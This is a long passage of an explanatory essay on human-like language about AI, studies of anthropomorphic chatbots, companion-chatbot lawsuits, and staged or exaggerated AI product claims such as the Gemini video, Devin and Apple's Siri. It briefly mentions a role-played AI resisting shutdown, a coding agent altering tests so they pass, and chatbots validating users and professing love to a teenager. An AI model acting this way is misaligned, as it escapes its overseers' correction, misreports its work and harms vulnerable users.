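Bender and Inie apply their categories so strictly that they object even to "ignores", because only something that could pay attention can ignore anything. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar suggestion in the grammar of "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France", where the verb puts ChatGPT in the position of a speaker.

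People also talk about what a thermometer "says", and nobody is misled. The verb is riskier with a chatbot, because a chatbot produces sentences that a person might have said and meant. This suggests judging a word by whether it is likely to mislead people about a particular product, instead of banning certain verbs.

### A company sentence, rewritten

Google has described AI agents as software that pursues goals and completes tasks for users. It credited them with "reasoning, planning, and memory" and "a level of autonomy to make decisions, learn, and adapt". LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026), in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, quote this as an example of misleading language. Without the human-like terms, it might read:

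The user types a task, and the software runs a language model. Some of the model's output is commands for other programs, such as a web browser. The software carries out these commands, adds the results to the model's input and runs the model again. It repeats this until the output contains a signal to stop. It also saves some text for later use. The user does not have to approve each step.

The rewrite shows that "learn" is ambiguous in the original. It could mean that Google retrains the model on what its customers do, or only that the software saves notes. A law firm with confidential files would want to know which is meant.

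But the rewrite also omits a true point from Google's version, that the software can attempt a task when nobody has set out the steps in advance. From the rewrite alone, a reader might imagine a fixed script. Bender and Inie's advice to describe what people use a system for would help here: "People use it to compare flights and fill in booking forms." None of these versions mentions how often the software succeeds, which is probably what a buyer most needs to know.

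### Hype and double meanings

*Anthropomorphism in AI* (Placani, 2024) argues that describing AI in human terms is itself part of AI hype, because attributing human traits to systems that lack them exaggerates their abilities. It also treats anthropomorphism as a fallacy that distorts moral judgements, such as whether to trust a system or whom to blame when it fails.

As with the ELIZA effect, the charge holds only if the system lacks the trait. It works well against an advertisement that says a chatbot "cares about you", but less well against one that says it "remembers your name", if the software stores the name and uses it in later conversations.

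LaCroix and colleagues explain how a company can benefit from such words without making a false statement. Many AI terms have several related senses. "Alignment" suggests moral harmony between machines and people, but in practice it often refers to training a model on human preferences. An investor may take the grand meaning while an engineer takes the narrow one, and a company can fall back on the narrow one if anyone objects. LaCroix and colleagues call this "glosslighting", a blend of "glossary" and "gaslighting".

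One of their examples is a well-known paper on prompting models to produce intermediate steps before an answer. Wei and colleagues left open whether the network was "actually 'reasoning'". People who saw only the title would have missed that caveat, because the title said without qualification that the method "Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models".

LaCroix and colleagues say that speakers can glosslight without intending to, if they could foresee the misunderstanding and institutions reward them for the vocabulary. This is fair to researchers who sincerely use the terms of their field, but it makes the accusation very easy to make. Computer scientists borrowed "memory" and "virus" from ordinary language too. To show that AI terms do more harm than those, critics need evidence that audiences understand the terms in their grand sense and act on that understanding. LaCroix and colleagues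 offer headlines and company statements, which show that the words have spread but not what readers believed.

### Do human-like descriptions raise trust?

The experiment by Inie, Druga and colleagues, which found no overall effect on trust, is the most direct test of the critics' claim about descriptions. It used eight pairs of fictitious products, such as two drones or two legal advisers, and each of the sixteen products had both a human-like description and a plain one. For every pair, participants read a human-like description of one product and a plain description of the other, then chose between them. Some chose which product they would trust for their own use, some chose which would give its users better results, and some answered both questions.

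One product in each pair, chosen at random, was described in human-like terms, so a general preference for such language would have pushed the human-like versions' share of the choices well above half. When asked about personal trust, people chose the human-like version 2,544 times (51%) and the other version 2,441 times, a difference small enough to be chance.

People did prefer the human-like pitches for some products, namely personal assistants and systems that recommend hobbies or investments. In the first of the two studies, pitches with words about thinking won 56.5% of the choices about personal trust, but those words appeared only in the pitches for these same products. When the second study used them for tutoring and shopping apps instead, the figure fell to 49.8%, so the products probably explain the first result better than the words do. The researchers also ran dozens of comparisons,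 so a few would have looked significant by chance.

The forced choice limits what the experiment can show, because many participants wrote that they had picked the product that would do less damage if it failed, such as a vehicle that carries goods instead of people. A brief choice between imaginary products also doesn't test whether someone who has used a chatbot for months relies on it too much. But the null result counts against the broad claim that human-like wording makes the public trust AI, and it deserves extra weight because Bender, who opposes such wording, co-wrote the paper.

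### Human-like behaviour over several turns

Ibrahim and colleagues, several of them at Google DeepMind, built AnthroBench, a benchmark that tests chatbots in conversation for 14 human-like behaviours, including claims to have a body and expressions of empathy. A language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, played the user in 960 five-turn conversations with each of four chatbots from 2024. Three other models checked every reply for 13 of the behaviours, and a behaviour counted if at least two of them found it. The researchers measured the remaining behaviour, the use of "I" and similar pronouns, with a simple count.

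All four chatbots behaved similarly. First-person pronouns and validation, meaning agreement with the user's feelings or views, each appeared in more than half of every chatbot's messages. For nine of the 14 behaviours, at least half of the first appearances came after the opening reply, so a single-question test would have missed them. Human-like behaviour was most common in conversations about friendship and life coaching, and a reply that contained it was more likely to be followed by another that did.

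In a sample exchange, a user describes feeling anxious at parties and asks how the chatbot copes. The reply includes "I've found it helpful to take some deep breaths", which is sensible advice based on an invented experience. But the user asked for it, and many of AnthroBench's opening prompts invite similar replies, so its percentages don't measure how often chatbots claim to have bodies in ordinary use.

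To test whether the behaviours affect how people see a chatbot, Ibrahim and colleagues had 1,101 adults talk to one of two versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro for 10 to 20 minutes. One version had instructions to show many of the behaviours and the other to show few. People rated the first as more human-like, giving it 4 out of 5, compared with 3.25 for the second. This confirms that the benchmark measures something users notice, but the study did not measure whether they trusted the chatbot more.

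Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, did measure trust. They did the work at Google Research, and Google has a commercial interest in the answer. They recruited 2,400 people, 400 in each of six countries, to chat with GPT-4o in their own languages for about four minutes. The researchers varied two things:

- **Presentation:** The chatbot had either a human emoji, a name such as Alex, informal language and uneven response times, or a robot emoji and quick, neutral replies.
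- **Sociability:** The chatbot either expressed warmth and asked friendly questions, or kept to the facts.

Participants rated the version with both human-like features about 0.39 points higher for human-likeness, on a five-point scale, than the version with neither, and sent it more messages. To measure trust, the researchers used a game with real incentives in which participants chose how many points, from 0 to 100, to entrust to the chatbot. They entrusted almost identical amounts to the two versions, and a further test ruled out all but a small difference. Human-like design did not make the chatbot seem more competent or intelligent either, which may be why trust stayed the same.

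The averages may hide differences between countries. In Brazil, human-like design raised people's reported trust and their wish to use the chatbot again. In Japan, the human-like presentation without the added warmth lowered both. These results are tentative, as Schimmelpfennig and colleagues acknowledge, because only about 100 people in each country used each version.

An earlier study in the same paper, with 1,100 people in ten countries, shows how much the answers depended on the question. When asked to rate the chatbot on a scale, 75% placed it towards the "conscious" end. When asked in their own words what had made it seem human or not, fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness. They wrote about the flow of the conversation, whether the chatbot understood their point of view, and how fast it replied. Many of the 75% may have had no view on chatbot consciousness until researchers asked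 for one.

Other experiments have found effects on trust. Ibrahim and colleagues cite Cohn and colleagues (2024), who found that human-like cues could make a system seem more accurate. The Google participants also talked mostly about everyday subjects such as food, where misplaced trust does little harm. People seeking medical advice might respond differently.

### The public's own metaphors

To study what people believe about AI, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, asked Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like…" and collected 11,790 usable answers between May 2023 and August 2024. The most common comparisons were with a tool and a brain, at about 10% each, followed by a search engine at 9% and an assistant at 8%, while only 57 people called AI a thief.

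Cheng and colleagues scored how human each metaphor was by using a language model to compare how well "he" or "she" fitted the sentence with how well "it" did. "AI is a teacher" counts as human-like because "he is a teacher" is more likely than "it is a teacher". Over the period, the share of human-like metaphors rose by 34%. Warmth, measured by how close an answer was to words such as "friendly", rose by 41%, while competence fell by 8%. Comparisons with teachers, friends and assistants became more common, and comparisons with computers and search engines became less common.

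That pattern does not fit the simplest account of hype, in which people come to see AI as both more human and more capable. Perhaps people who had used chatbots by 2024 found them pleasant but unreliable. The scores also measure beliefs only indirectly, since a person who calls AI an assistant may be describing what it does, or repeating the name companies give it, without believing that it is a person.

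People's metaphors helped to predict their trust in AI. A statistical model that included the metaphors and the scores for warmth, competence and human-likeness accounted for 21% of the variation in trust, compared with 12% for a model based on demographics, use of AI tools and the date. But this is a correlation, and people who already trust AI may choose friendlier metaphors. Women were also more likely than men to use human-like metaphors, yet they tended to trust AI less.

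### How strong the evidence is

Two reviews from 2026 show that little of the debate rests on experiments. For *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives on Anthropomorphising*, Ferrario, Vinay and colleagues (2026) searched eight databases and found 910 records. Only 22 met their criteria for work on the ethics of human-like chatbots, and only six of those reported empirical studies. Ferrario and colleagues mapped the arguments without grading the quality of the studies, so the number of papers that warn of a risk does not indicate how strong the evidence for it is.

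Freire and colleagues list 21 concerns, from false beliefs to effects on society. Their paper is a narrative review, meaning they selected literature to explain the subject instead of systematically searching for all of it. The list helps in deciding what to test, but it can't show which harms are common.

The best summary of the experiments is a 2025 meta-analysis by Klein, which Ferrario and colleagues describe. It pooled studies of human-like cues in text chatbots and found that the cues had a small positive effect on people's social responses, which include attitudes, rapport, trust and behaviour. The effect varied with the type of cue and the task. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found no effect on trust in short chats about food, which is compatible with a small average effect.

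Researchers also disagree about which effects of human-like chatbots are beneficial. Ferrario and colleagues discuss a review of consumer studies that treats greater trust as a benefit, but ethicists often consider it a danger. Whether greater trust is good depends on whether the chatbot deserves it, which a study can't determine by measuring trust alone.

### Companion chatbots in court

The most serious allegations concern people who formed attachments to chatbots. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, who had helped develop LaMDA, left Google and founded Character.AI, where people chat with invented characters. In 2023 an American teenager, Sewell Setzer III, began talking to one modelled on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. According to The Ethics Centre's *Machine without a ghost*, the exchanges became obsessive and sexual over several months, and the chatbot's messages professed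 love for him. He took his own life in early 2024, aged 14.

His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, its founders and Google that October. She alleged that they had deliberately made the chatbots seem like real people and had offered them to children without adequate safeguards. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of the case to go ahead, without deciding whether the claims were true. The judge declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the First Amendment. Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats in November 2025, and in January 2026 it and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families. The settlement did not resolve whether the chatbot had caused her son's death.

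OpenAI has faced similar claims. Matthew and Maria Raine sued the company in California in August 2025, after the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and drew him away from his family. In November, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death, saying that he had broken its terms of use and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Lawyers filed seven more suits against OpenAI that month, some over suicides and others over delusions.

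Chat logs can show what a chatbot wrote, but it is much harder to show that its messages contributed to a death, because that requires evidence about everything else in the person's life. Even a court that found they had contributed might not blame human-like design, since an impersonal program that failed to respond properly to someone in danger could also do harm. Critics of human-like design have to show that the chatbot's affectionate language and first-person voice made matters worse, for example by keeping a teenager talking to it when he might have turned to a relative.

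Research on that question is limited. Bender and Inie cite a link between frequent romantic chats with AI and higher levels of depression, but the chats may make people unhappy or unhappy people may seek them out. Ibrahim and colleagues cite work suggesting that expressions of attachment may foster dependence, and that agreeing with false beliefs can reinforce delusions in vulnerable people. Validation, one of the two most common behaviours in their tests, is therefore more worrying in some conversations than in others.

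The null results on trust don't refute these concerns. An experiment in which 2,400 people chat for four minutes about everyday subjects could easily miss a severe harm that affects one user in 100,000 after months of use. With hundreds of millions of users, a harm that rare would still affect thousands of people.

Ferrario and colleagues report several proposals that don't require proof of an average effect. Companion apps could tell users at the start of each session that they are talking to software, limit children's time on the service, and be judged by users' well-being instead of how long they stay. Mental health chatbots could include a button that contacts a human professional. Most of these measures could help even if human-likeness is not the main cause of harm, though the reminders may do little for people who already know they are talking to software.

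### The role-play account

Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist at Imperial College London and Google DeepMind and a co-author of the AnthroBench paper, has suggested a way to describe chatbots in everyday language without assuming that they have minds. In *Role Play with Large Language Models*, published in Nature in 2023, he, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds argued that people should think of a chatbot as playing a character. A user can then say that the character "wants" something and leave open whether the model wants anything, just as theatregoers say that Hamlet wants revenge without supposing that the actor does.

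Their account also includes an important difference from a human actor. Suppose a chatbot plays twenty questions and has to "think of" an object. The user asks several questions, gives up and requests the answer, which is a mouse. If the user then makes the software generate that last reply again, the answer may be a different object that fits all the earlier replies just as well. A person would normally have chosen one object at the start. The model had only produced replies that were consistent with several objects, and in Shanahan's view it keeps several possible characters open in the same way. (A newer model that writes hidden notes before it replies could choose an object there, if the software kept the notes between turns.)

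This explains the LaMDA case well. Lemoine's questions set up a scene with a sentient machine, the Post reporter's set up one with ordinary software, and LaMDA's output suited each. An incidental result from AnthroBench also supports this explanation. People who read the conversations rated the simulated user at 4.46 out of 5 for human-likeness and the four chatbots at 3.47 on average. The simulated user was the same language model as one of the four chatbots, but with instructions to play a person.

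The account is still a human metaphor, since an actor intends to pretend, while a model may have no intentions. It also explains changes in a chatbot's character better than consistency, and developers now train chatbots heavily to keep to a single assistant persona. Shanahan and his colleagues pointed out that role play can still be dangerous, because a model playing a character determined to avoid shutdown could do real damage if it had access to email or a bank account. Messages from a character who professes love may also affect a lonely teenager in the same way whether or not there is any feeling behind them.

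### The case for mental terms

Some uses of mental language make sense without the idea of role play. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that people can often predict a system best by treating it as though it had beliefs and goals, an approach he called the intentional stance. Someone playing against a chess program does better to assume that it wants to win than to study its code. A programmer who thinks of a coding agent as "trying to make the tests pass" has reason to check whether it has altered the tests instead of fixing the program. An accurate description in terms of tokens and weights would not give the programmer that reason.

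The approach goes wrong when people extend it too far. A user who treats LaMDA as having beliefs might also expect it to have a childhood and a fear of death, and then find its output on both subjects convincing. Each mental term therefore needs its own evidence. "Hallucination" is a poor term by this standard, because it suggests a disorder of perception and so misleads readers about when to expect invented citations. "Fabrication" is a little better, though it can imply an intention to deceive.

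Human-like interfaces also have practical advantages. Many people find it easier to ask a question in ordinary language than to learn commands. In Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' ten-country study, 76% of participants wanted a chatbot that was more human-like than the one they had tried. Ferrario and colleagues found authors who argue that such chatbots can offer relief, make people more open to seeking care and provide help when no professional is available. But most of these benefits don't depend on the chatbot claiming to have feelings, so a company could remove the declarations of love and keep the conversational interface.

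Bender and Inie's advice to avoid "skills" and "good at" also has a drawback. "This model is good at arithmetic" is a testable claim about how often it gets sums right, and it need not imply an inner life. Freire and colleagues, who take the risks of anthropomorphism seriously, accept that not every psychological description of an AI system is mistaken. They suggest "agentic tool" for software that can pursue a goal with some independence but whose aims and limits are set by people.

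Sometimes a word normally used for people is the most accurate way to describe what a model does. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote rhyming couplets. They found that before the model began the second line, its internal activity represented a word that could end that line. When they suppressed that activity, the model wrote a line with a different ending. "Planning" is a reasonable name for choosing the end of a line before writing the rest, and using it does not imply that the model has human feelings such as enjoyment.

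## 2023–2025: Staged demos and exaggerated product claims

Even a carefully worded description of a product misleads people if the product can't do what the description says. Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argued in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* that scholars, reporters and policymakers gave too little thought to the possibility that AI products don't work. Companies present their systems as working, but Raji and colleagues found that critics who warned about bias, manipulation or machines escaping human control also assumed the systems worked. They called such warnings "criti-hype", Lee Vinsel's word for criticism that depends on the hype it attacks.

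They took a public database of more than 800 AI incidents and controversies, picked out 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which the technology had failed, and sorted the failures into four classes:

| Class | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible tasks | The data has no real link to the thing predicted, or nobody can collect the right data | Inferring criminality from a face |
| Engineering failures | Bad design, poor execution or missing safeguards | A smoke and carbon monoxide alarm that an accidental wave could switch off |
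| Post-deployment failures | The system meets conditions, attackers or uses that its developers did not plan for | A search engine that answered a question about seizures with a list of things not to do |
| Communication failures | The seller invents, overstates or misdescribes what the product does | ScaleFactor's "AI" bookkeeping, which accountants mostly did by hand |

A database of controversies can't show how often AI products fail, because it rarely includes products that work. The classes of failure are still useful for judging claims years later. Better models won't make it possible to detect criminality from a face, but they can make an exaggerated claim about a chatbot come true. Most of the famous cases since ChatGPT are communication failures.

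### Google's Gemini video

Google announced Gemini, its competitor to GPT-4, on 6 December 2023. In the launch video, the model appeared to watch a presenter's hands and talk about what they were doing. It identified drawings, followed a ball under shuffled cups and commented on a sleight-of-hand trick. When the presenter silently made three gestures, Gemini identified the game as rock, paper, scissors.

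No such conversation took place. Google told Bloomberg that it had made the video by "using still image frames from the footage, and prompting via text", in a statement quoted in Pixel Envy's *Google's Tricky Gemini Demo*. *How it's Made* (Chen, 2023), a Google blog post published the same day as the video, gives some of the prompts. Given only a photograph of a fist, Gemini described a person knocking on a wooden door. It identified the game when staff put all three gestures in one picture and typed "Hint: it's a game". For the cups, staff explained a notation for the ball's position and gave two worked examples before asking about a new swap. Chen wrote that the model would not always get this right, and that swapping two empty cups sometimes seemed to cause errors.

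Fortune (2023) reported that Sissie Hsiao, a Google vice president, insisted that the video was "completely real", as were all the prompts and responses. Gemini may well have produced every response, but the video left out the hint, and following speech and movement in real time is much harder than labelling a still picture. The disclosures did not help much. According to Kelley Drye's *Google Unlists Gemini Video After NAD Inquiry*, the video opened with the words "Sequences shortened throughout", and viewers had to click "more" to learn that Google had also reduced the delays and shortened the outputs.

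The National Advertising Division (NAD), the American advertising industry's self-regulator, opened an inquiry into the video. Google agreed to unlist the video in September 2024, so people could no longer find it by searching, but left it in the blog post explaining how staff had made it. The NAD never ruled on whether the video was misleading (BBB National Programs, *Following National Advertising Division Inquiry, Google Voluntarily Unlists Video*, 2024).

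What Google's staged Gemini video showed was false when it was released but roughly true about sixteen months later. The Decoder's *Gemini co-lead Oriol Vinyals addresses criticism of Google Deepmind's staged multimodal demo* (2023) accepted that Gemini had the underlying abilities and noted that GPT-4 already had them. By the spring of 2025, Google offered a phone app in which Gemini could talk with users about live video from the camera.

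### Devin, the "AI software engineer"

In March 2024 the start-up Cognition presented Devin as a fully autonomous software engineer that could learn new technologies, fix bugs and build whole applications. One video showed it completing a paid job from the freelance marketplace Upwork. Cognition also reported that Devin had resolved 13.86% of issues on the programming benchmark SWE-bench, which was about three times the previous best but still only about one issue in seven.

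The software developer Carl Brown checked the Upwork video and argued that Devin had not done what the customer asked. He did the job himself in 36 minutes, while Devin spent six hours on it and failed, according to ITPro's *The world's first AI software engineer isn't living up to expectations*.

*Thoughts On A Month With Devin* (Husain, Flath and Whitaker, 2025) describes how three developers at the research company Answer.AI then used Devin for a month. Of the 20 tasks they gave it, 14 failed, three succeeded and three were inconclusive. In one success, Devin copied data from Notion, a note-taking program, into a Google spreadsheet. This took about an hour, but only a few minutes of the developer's time. They also asked Devin to put several applications into a single deployment on the hosting service Railway, which Railway did not allow. Devin spent more than a day on the task and invented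 features that did not exist.

In Husain, Flath and Whitaker's list of 20 tasks, Devin succeeded at none of the nine that involved analysing or changing existing code, and at three of the other eleven. This suggests a pattern, although the team wrote that it could find none that predicted which tasks would work. Several of the failures also involved Answer.AI's in-house tools, which probably appeared little in the training data of Devin's underlying model. The evidence is weak because there were few tasks, and the team chose them as it went along and graded them by its own judgement.

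Another early user, an engineer at the AI company Liquid AI, had a similar experience. *Testing Devin* (2024) reports that the engineer gave Devin ten tasks in December 2024, at a cost of $212, and that one fully succeeded. Four months later, the engineer was paying for a personal subscription. *Thoughts on Devin after four months* (2025) compares using Devin to having three to five interns and calls $500 a month a good investment, but warns that it still fails when tasks become slightly more complex.

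Cognition eventually described its product in much the same way. In a mock performance review, Cognition (2025) called Devin "senior-level at codebase understanding but junior at execution", and recommended it for clearly specified work that would take a junior engineer four to eight hours. It reported that customers had accepted hundreds of thousands of Devin's code changes, which is good evidence that the product had become useful, though the count would be more informative alongside the number they rejected. At launch, Devin was unreliable and Cognition exaggerated what it could do. The company later improved the product and toned down its claims.

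### Human workers behind the software

Amazon's Just Walk Out system uses cameras and shelf sensors to work out what customers have taken, so they can leave without going through a checkout. In April 2024 Amazon said it would remove the system from its Fresh supermarkets in the United States. The news site The Information had reported that about 1,000 people in India worked on Just Walk Out, and that in 2022 reviewers had to check about 700 of every 1,000 sales, compared with an internal target of 50.

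On social media this became a story about 1,000 people watching customers shop. Amazon denied that anyone watched live, and said the workers mostly labelled video to improve the software and checked a small minority of visits in which it could not tell what someone had bought. The Information's figure and Amazon's "small minority" can't both be right for the same period, and Amazon did not publish a review rate to settle the question. Even at a 70% review rate, the software was doing part of the job, but critics can fairly say that it needed far more help than its name suggested.

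Tesla's Optimus robots poured drinks, played games and chatted with guests at a company event near Los Angeles in October 2024. Elon Musk told the audience that the robots would walk among them, but did not mention that Tesla employees were remotely controlling much of what they did. Guests found out the same night, in one case by asking a robot, whose voice replied that a human was assisting it. Bloomberg later reported that the robots could walk without remote control. Operators are a normal part of robotics research, since their movements provide training data, but the talking and bartending that most impressed the guests depended on them.

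In April 2025, federal prosecutors in New York charged Albert Saniger, the founder of Nate, with securities fraud and wire fraud. Nate was a shopping app that was supposed to complete purchases on any retailer's website. According to the indictment, Saniger raised more than $40 million by telling investors that the app placed orders with AI and needed people only in unusual cases, when its automation rate was effectively zero and hundreds of contractors in the Philippines were filling in the forms by hand. Prosecutors still have to prove these allegations. Nate ran out of money in 2023, and its investors lost almost everything.

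Raji and colleagues point out that hidden labour doesn't in itself make a product unsafe, though customers may trust it more than they should. A shopper's order arrives the same way whether a person or software entered it. The difference matters much more to an investor, because software can handle a million extra orders cheaply and a call centre can't.

### The exaggerated debunking of Builder.ai

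Builder.ai, a London company backed by Microsoft, sold apps that it said customers could create with help from an AI assistant called Natasha. When the company collapsed in 2025, Mashable, India's Business Standard and other outlets reported that Natasha was really 700 engineers in India.

The Pragmatic Engineer's *Builder.ai did not “fake AI with 700 engineers”* rejects the claim that the company's AI was really 700 engineers. Former employees said that about 15 engineers had built a working code generator, which ran on OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude. The company also hired outside firms to supply between 500 and 1,000 developers in several countries to build apps for its clients, which is probably where the figure of 700 came from. It had not hidden these developers, and in a 2021 advertisement its AI assistant, Natasha, promised that "me and my network of geeks" would build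 the customer's idea. The Financial Times traced the viral story to a cryptocurrency enthusiast on X, and a newsletter writer then spread it to more than 500,000 followers on LinkedIn. The Pragmatic Engineer had repeated it too, and its article is partly a correction.

The former employees had a reason to defend their work, because they feared the story would hurt their careers. But they gave specific details, and the article also points out that hiring hundreds of people to imitate a code generator would have been pointless by 2024, since a real one was faster and cheaper.

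But in 2019, when the company was still called Engineer.ai, the Wall Street Journal reported that human engineers did most of the work the company attributed to AI. The viral story may have seemed believable in 2025 because something similar had been true six years earlier.

The evidence of wrongdoing at Builder.ai that emerged in 2025 concerned its sales figures, not the 700 engineers. Bloomberg's *Startup Builder.ai Overestimated Sales by 300% to Creditors* (2025) reported that the company told lenders to expect sales of $220 million for 2024, when actual sales were about $50 million. Bloomberg's *Builder.ai Faked Deals With VerSe to Inflate Sales, Sources Say* (2025) reported that it had also exchanged bills of roughly equal size with an Indian company, VerSe Innovation, which sources described as a way to inflate sales. VerSe denied this.

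### Apple's missing Siri features

In June 2024 Apple announced a more personal version of its voice assistant, Siri, which would use information from a user's messages, calendar and apps. It advertised the feature when the iPhone 16 went on sale that September. Complex's *Apple’s $250M Siri Settlement Could Pay iPhone Owners Up to $95* describes an advertisement in which the actor Bella Ramsey asked Siri for the name of someone they had met months earlier.

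Buyers of the new phone could not do this. Nover's *Apple faces false advertising lawsuit over AI promises* cites a Bloomberg report that the technology was a "barely working prototype" when the campaign began. Apple postponed the feature in March 2025 and withdrew the advertisement. The NAD concluded that Apple had wrongly suggested the new Siri was "available now", according to CTV News' *Apple agrees to US$250M settlement over AI Siri claims*.

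In May 2026 Apple agreed to pay $250 million to settle a class action, without admitting wrongdoing. The settlement covers roughly 36 million American owners, according to The Next Web, and offers an estimated $25 per phone. Even before lawyers' fees, the fund could pay that amount for at most 10 million phones, so payments can reach $25 only if most owners don't claim.

Engadget's *How to get your cut of Apple's $250 million Siri settlement* reports that Apple delivered the full set of features with iOS 27 in the autumn of 2026, after partnering with Google to use Gemini. People had bought phones for those features two years earlier.

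### Fines, settlements and a reversal

American regulators could act against such claims under old laws. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can pursue any misleading claim that matters to consumers. It doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive or that anyone believed the claim. Raji and colleagues explain that a product's design can count as an implied claim.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) brought its first cases over "AI washing" in March 2024. Delphia, an investment adviser, had claimed that it used machine learning on its clients' own data to predict which companies would do well. Global Predictions had called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". The SEC found that both firms had made false claims. Both settled without admitting or denying the findings. Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000.

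In January 2025 the SEC also acted against Presto Automation, which had said that its drive-through voice system removed the need for staff to take orders. Most orders still required human help. The SEC imposed no fine, because the company was in financial trouble.

The FTC announced five cases in September 2024 under the name Operation AI Comply:

- DoNotPay sold "the world's first robot lawyer" without testing whether its output was as good as a human lawyer's. It paid $193,000 and had to notify past subscribers.
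- Ascend Ecom, Ecommerce Empire Builders and FBA Machine promised large incomes from online shops supposedly powered by AI. The FTC alleged that Ascend had cost its customers at least $25 million and FBA Machine more than $15.9 million. Federal courts temporarily halted all three.
- Rytr sold a writing tool that could produce detailed customer reviews with no basis in anything the user had typed. It accepted a ban on selling such a service.

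The FTC continued this work after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. It finalized the DoNotPay order that February. In April it announced a settlement with Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, independent testing found that the detector was 53% accurate on general text, barely better than chance.

The FTC reversed the Rytr order in December 2025, after the White House issued a plan that included a review of past FTC actions that might burden AI innovation. The commission said the original complaint had not shown a violation of the law. The reversal matters less to critics of hype than it might seem, because Rytr was accused of supplying a tool that people could use to deceive others, not of exaggerating what the tool could do. The FTC did not change its legal theory about false claims.

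DoNotPay and the two investment advisers paid a total of only $593,000, while Apple's settlement of a private lawsuit was more than 400 times as large. The NAD can't fine anyone, but its rulings are quite specific. Advertising Week describes one in which the NAD told Microsoft to disclose important limits on its Business Chat assistant, and another in which it told a maker of baby monitors to state prominently how close the camera had to be for its detection features to work.

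### Ten "unsolved" mathematics problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of open questions, which Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester tracks on a website. In October 2025 Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten problems "listed as open" on the site. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, changed the claim to "GPT-5 just found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", and added that all had been open for decades.

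eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* reports that Bloom called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found published papers that solved the problems and that Bloom had not known about. "Open" on his website meant only that he knew of no solution. Weil deleted the post. Sellke's wording was defensible, if easy to misread, because one can "find" a solution in existing papers, but Weil's was false because it called the problems "previously unsolved".

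Some of the criticism was also inaccurate. Olson (2025) wrote in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check* that the model had scraped answers from the internet and "regurgitated them as its own". By Bloom's account, the model had pointed to the papers, and an executive had claimed too much. Finding a forgotten proof in an old paper, perhaps one that uses different terminology, is also useful. Over the following months, AI tools helped move about 100 Erdős problems to the "solved" column, mostly through such searches.

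Within a year, a model was solving open problems itself. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a test of 68 unsolved problems that Bloom, who had corrected Weil, considered important and difficult. Epoch AI gave each model one attempt per problem and stopped each attempt after $300 or 72 hours. The models had no internet access and had to write their proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, disproving one conjecture for $218 and proving another for $247. Four other models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, solved none.

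Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts with larger budgets and kept those results separate from the official score. Astra solved three more problems. It succeeded in 14 of its 20 attempts at the five problems it solved at least once, and failed in all 172 attempts at the others. The total cost was more than $220,000.

The requirement to use Lean probably makes these scores too low as a measure of mathematical ability. An OpenAI model had earlier settled another Erdős problem with an 18-page proof. The Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines because it had to build up a deep result that the written proof could cite. Astra's successes can't come from memorized answers, since nobody knew a solution to any of the 68 problems when Epoch AI assembled the test in August 2026. By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of them, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), many in OpenAI's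 release of more than 700 proofs. Epoch AI complained in September that companies disclosed little about how they obtained such results.

Weil's post is still false, because it was about GPT-5 and ten particular problems. Even GPT-5.5, a later model, solved none of Bloom's 68 problems, though those are harder than most on his site. But Olson had treated the blunder as a sign that OpenAI's path to very capable machines was getting "fuzzier", and that forecast did badly. An exaggerated claim is weak evidence about what the next model will do, though it is good evidence about the person who made it.

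### Questions to ask about a demo

Few buyers or reporters can inspect a company's code, but they can ask how it made a demonstration. For the Gemini video and the Siri advertisement, asking whether the product was running live would have been enough. The Optimus robots really did pour drinks in front of the guests, so the useful question was who intervened and how often. The same question applies to Nate and Just Walk Out. Almost every system gets some human help, so the answer should include a rate, such as the number of orders per thousand that a person had to check.

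Devin's Upwork video also leaves open whether Cognition chose the task before or after seeing how Devin did on it, and how many other attempts failed. A company could try fifty jobs and release an unedited video of the only one that worked, even though its product failed 98% of the time.

Readers can answer all four of these questions about Epoch AI's test. Bloom picked the problems beforehand, the model worked without human help, and it failed on 66 of them in its official run. Asking them would not have caught Weil's mistake, however, because GPT-5 really had found ten solutions in already published papers. To catch it, someone would have had to ask Bloom what "open" meant on his website.

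## 2024: Predictive AI, generative AI and "snake oil"

Google's models eventually improved enough to do roughly what its staged Gemini video had shown. But Arvind Narayanan has argued since 2019 that better models won't fix products that are supposed to predict what a particular person will do. He made this argument in *How to recognize AI snake oil*, a talk at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology whose slides said that much of what companies sell as AI "does not and cannot work". He put the slides online on 19 November 2019, and people downloaded them tens of thousands of times, according to *Introducing the AI Snake Oil book*.

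His opening example was software that scores job applicants by analysing their body language and speech in a 30-second video. He called it "essentially an elaborate random number generator", but his evidence was common sense and expert agreement rather than a test.

### From the talk to the book

The talk sorted AI applications into three groups:

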